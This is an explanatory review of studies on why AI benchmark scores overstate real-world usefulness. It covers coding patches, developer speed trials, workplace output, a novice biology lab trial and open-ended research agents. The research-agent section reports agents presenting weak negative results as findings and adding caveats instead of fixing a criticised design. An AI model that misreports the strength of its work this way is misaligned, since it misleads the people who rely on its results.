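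The acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the test score after this adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an unadjusted acceptance rate of about 23%. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on only 47 patches. Using the low end of that range would make the adjusted gap about 16 points, and using the high end would make it about 30, so the adjustment reduces the gap but does not eliminate it.

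Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Tests can also reject good patches, but METR found little sign of this. The maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is surprising because OpenAI's audit found many unfair tests in the same benchmark. However, the maintainers' check was small and didn't include Django, the source of nearly half the tasks.

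The gap exists because the tests check less than maintainers do. The maintainers reviewed the same patches the tests were run on, so inconsistency between runs can't explain it. Slow adoption can't either, since nobody had to learn a tool. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. Newer models may also do better. Among the five models in the study, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the analysis included only models that led the field at release.

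Differences in code quality count against a strong version of the claim about selection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so Anthropic evidently made progress on something that SWE-bench doesn't reward. OpenAI reported scores on the same benchmark, but GPT-5's code quality was much weaker.

### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which surprised METR and other experts. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

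Random assignment rules out the possibility that developers had merely used AI on their harder tasks. It doesn't show whether the slowdown came from tasks unlike those in the benchmark, from unreliable output or from inexperience with the tools. A second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, gave different results, according to METR (2026):

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
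|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data very weak evidence, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the true speed-up was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

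*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI. Even if the improvement since early 2025 is real, it could come from better models or from developers learning to use them, since both happened over the same months.

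### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

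The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise may have had nothing to do with AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to co-workers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Using two stricter methods, they estimated the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

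The company had made the number of merged pull requests a target, so Goodhart's law is an obvious concern. Developers could have raised the count by splitting the same work into more pull requests, but the median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. However, merged pull requests received less human review, which the count doesn't measure. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment in review fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84%.

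Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But untidy code, one of the reasons METR's maintainers rejected patches, can stay in a project for years.

The timing suggests adoption was slow. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. However, better models also came out during this period. He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each of three major releases, but an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to have just as large an effect. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

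### Far more code, somewhat more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what happened to the extra code. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one with a similar developer from the year before, since developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside them.

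| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | +10% | +20% |

Adding agents that work without supervision brings the total increase to about 180% for commits but 30% for releases. The 180% is an average of individual percentage changes, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62%. People may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the estimates. To check for this bias, the researchers looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise after adoption, which they treat as an upper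 limit on the bias.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference between commits and releases to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. If AI triples the amount of code and reviewers work no faster, most of the extra code has to wait, even if it is perfect. The doubled load on reviewers at He and colleagues' company fits this account. But releases would also lag if much of the new code was unreliable and developers had to discard it. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule that out.

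The researchers also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

The overall size of the gain is still unsettled. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

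### Novices in a laboratory

Leading models have outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with such scores help novices succeed at laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone through tasks that modelled the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the web without AI.

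Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the web group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit or harm. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the web group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The other results favour AI slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably gives a modest benefit, though a much smaller one than its better-than-expert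 benchmark scores might suggest.

An unrepresentative test is probably part of the reason, since written questions can't measure manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Low reliability also played a part, because the models often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so lack of use doesn't explain the result, but they may not have known what to ask. The trial doesn't show how much each factor contributed, or how people would do with later models.

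### Tests made from paid work

Some researchers have tried to reduce the gap by building benchmarks from the kind of work people are paid for. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers self-contained tasks from many kinds of digital work. The model receives the documents it needs and usually produces another document. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real jobs from Upwork, a website where customers hire freelancers. Human graders judge the results for both benchmarks. For the Remote Labor Index, they decide whether the customer would probably have been satisfied.

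In an Epoch AI podcast episode recorded before June 2026, Greg Burnham described GDPval as close to saturated and the Remote Labor Index as far from it. Most of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index involved images or other media, and models failed some of them badly. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo in a graphics program, produced an unrecognisable blob.

This contrast comes mainly from the difference in tasks, which shows how much the result depends on which paid work a benchmark includes. Slow adoption can't explain it, because neither benchmark requires a person to work with the model. Old models are also an unlikely explanation, since Burnham was describing the state of both tests at the same time. Burnham doesn't say whether models failed the same freelance jobs every time, so low reliability may have contributed.

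Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski noted that OpenAI had presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation, but that productivity statistics had not moved to match. Burnham thought it was too much to expect self-contained tasks to predict automation. He cited Florian Brand, who had worked on a report about GDPval and compared its tasks to fixing bugs or adding small features in software, where AI has transformed how programmers work without automating their profession.

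### Research without an answer key

AI research is an important case because companies hope to automate it. Agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a fixed score. They gave each of the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for using the model. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

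The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose sensible directions at first, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

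The models were recent and no person had to adopt a tool, so the result points to an unrepresentative test, because improving a known score doesn't require deciding what is worth measuring. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Two papers and three runs are too few to show how often agents would succeed. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on their questions, and nobody tested what a person could do in six days.

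### Whether evaluation culture caused the gaps

The research agents may be weak at judgement because companies trained them mainly on tasks that a program can score, or because judgement is harder than engineering to learn or to turn into a training task. Similarly, developers may have neglected code quality because SWE-bench ignores it, or because a program can more easily check whether code works than whether it is tidy.

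To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare models whose developers had aimed at a benchmark to different degrees, and check whether the models aimed hardest at it were less useful than their scores predicted. The equal-training experiments made a similar comparison using scores on other tests. The workplace studies mostly compare people with and without AI, or before and after they adopt it, which measures how much AI helps but not why it doesn't help more.

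Some of the gaps clearly have other causes. Reviewers would need time to read code, and novices would need to learn to use a pipette, even without leaderboards.

### Gains that reached users

Higher scores also appear to have carried over to use. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits fell from an initial peak, then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply when Opus 4.5, which had done well on benchmarks, replaced them. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model stayed the same throughout, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later gains came more from better models than from practice.

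This conflicts with He and colleagues' emphasis on accumulated use. The comparison with autocomplete helps, but autocomplete is simple to use, so its users may have had little left to learn. The Claude Code data also end in December 2025, only weeks after Opus 4.5 came out. Still, in both studies the benefit grew while benchmark scores were rising, which would be odd if the scores reflected only test preparation.

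Burnham argues that coding agents have proved useful even on work that doesn't obviously resemble benchmark tasks, perhaps because companies train them on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, the agents' usefulness comes partly from broad training, and a benchmark score is informative only while companies keep training for more than the benchmark.

Adamczewski is less satisfied. Had he known in 2020 that AI would answer half the questions on a test like GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark, and that each new test will therefore disappoint in the same way. Burnham replied that people had expected too much of benchmarks, and cited the investment in AI and the revenue from it as evidence that the progress was real. Revenue shows that customers find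 the systems worth paying for, but not how well the scores predicted which work the systems would be good at.
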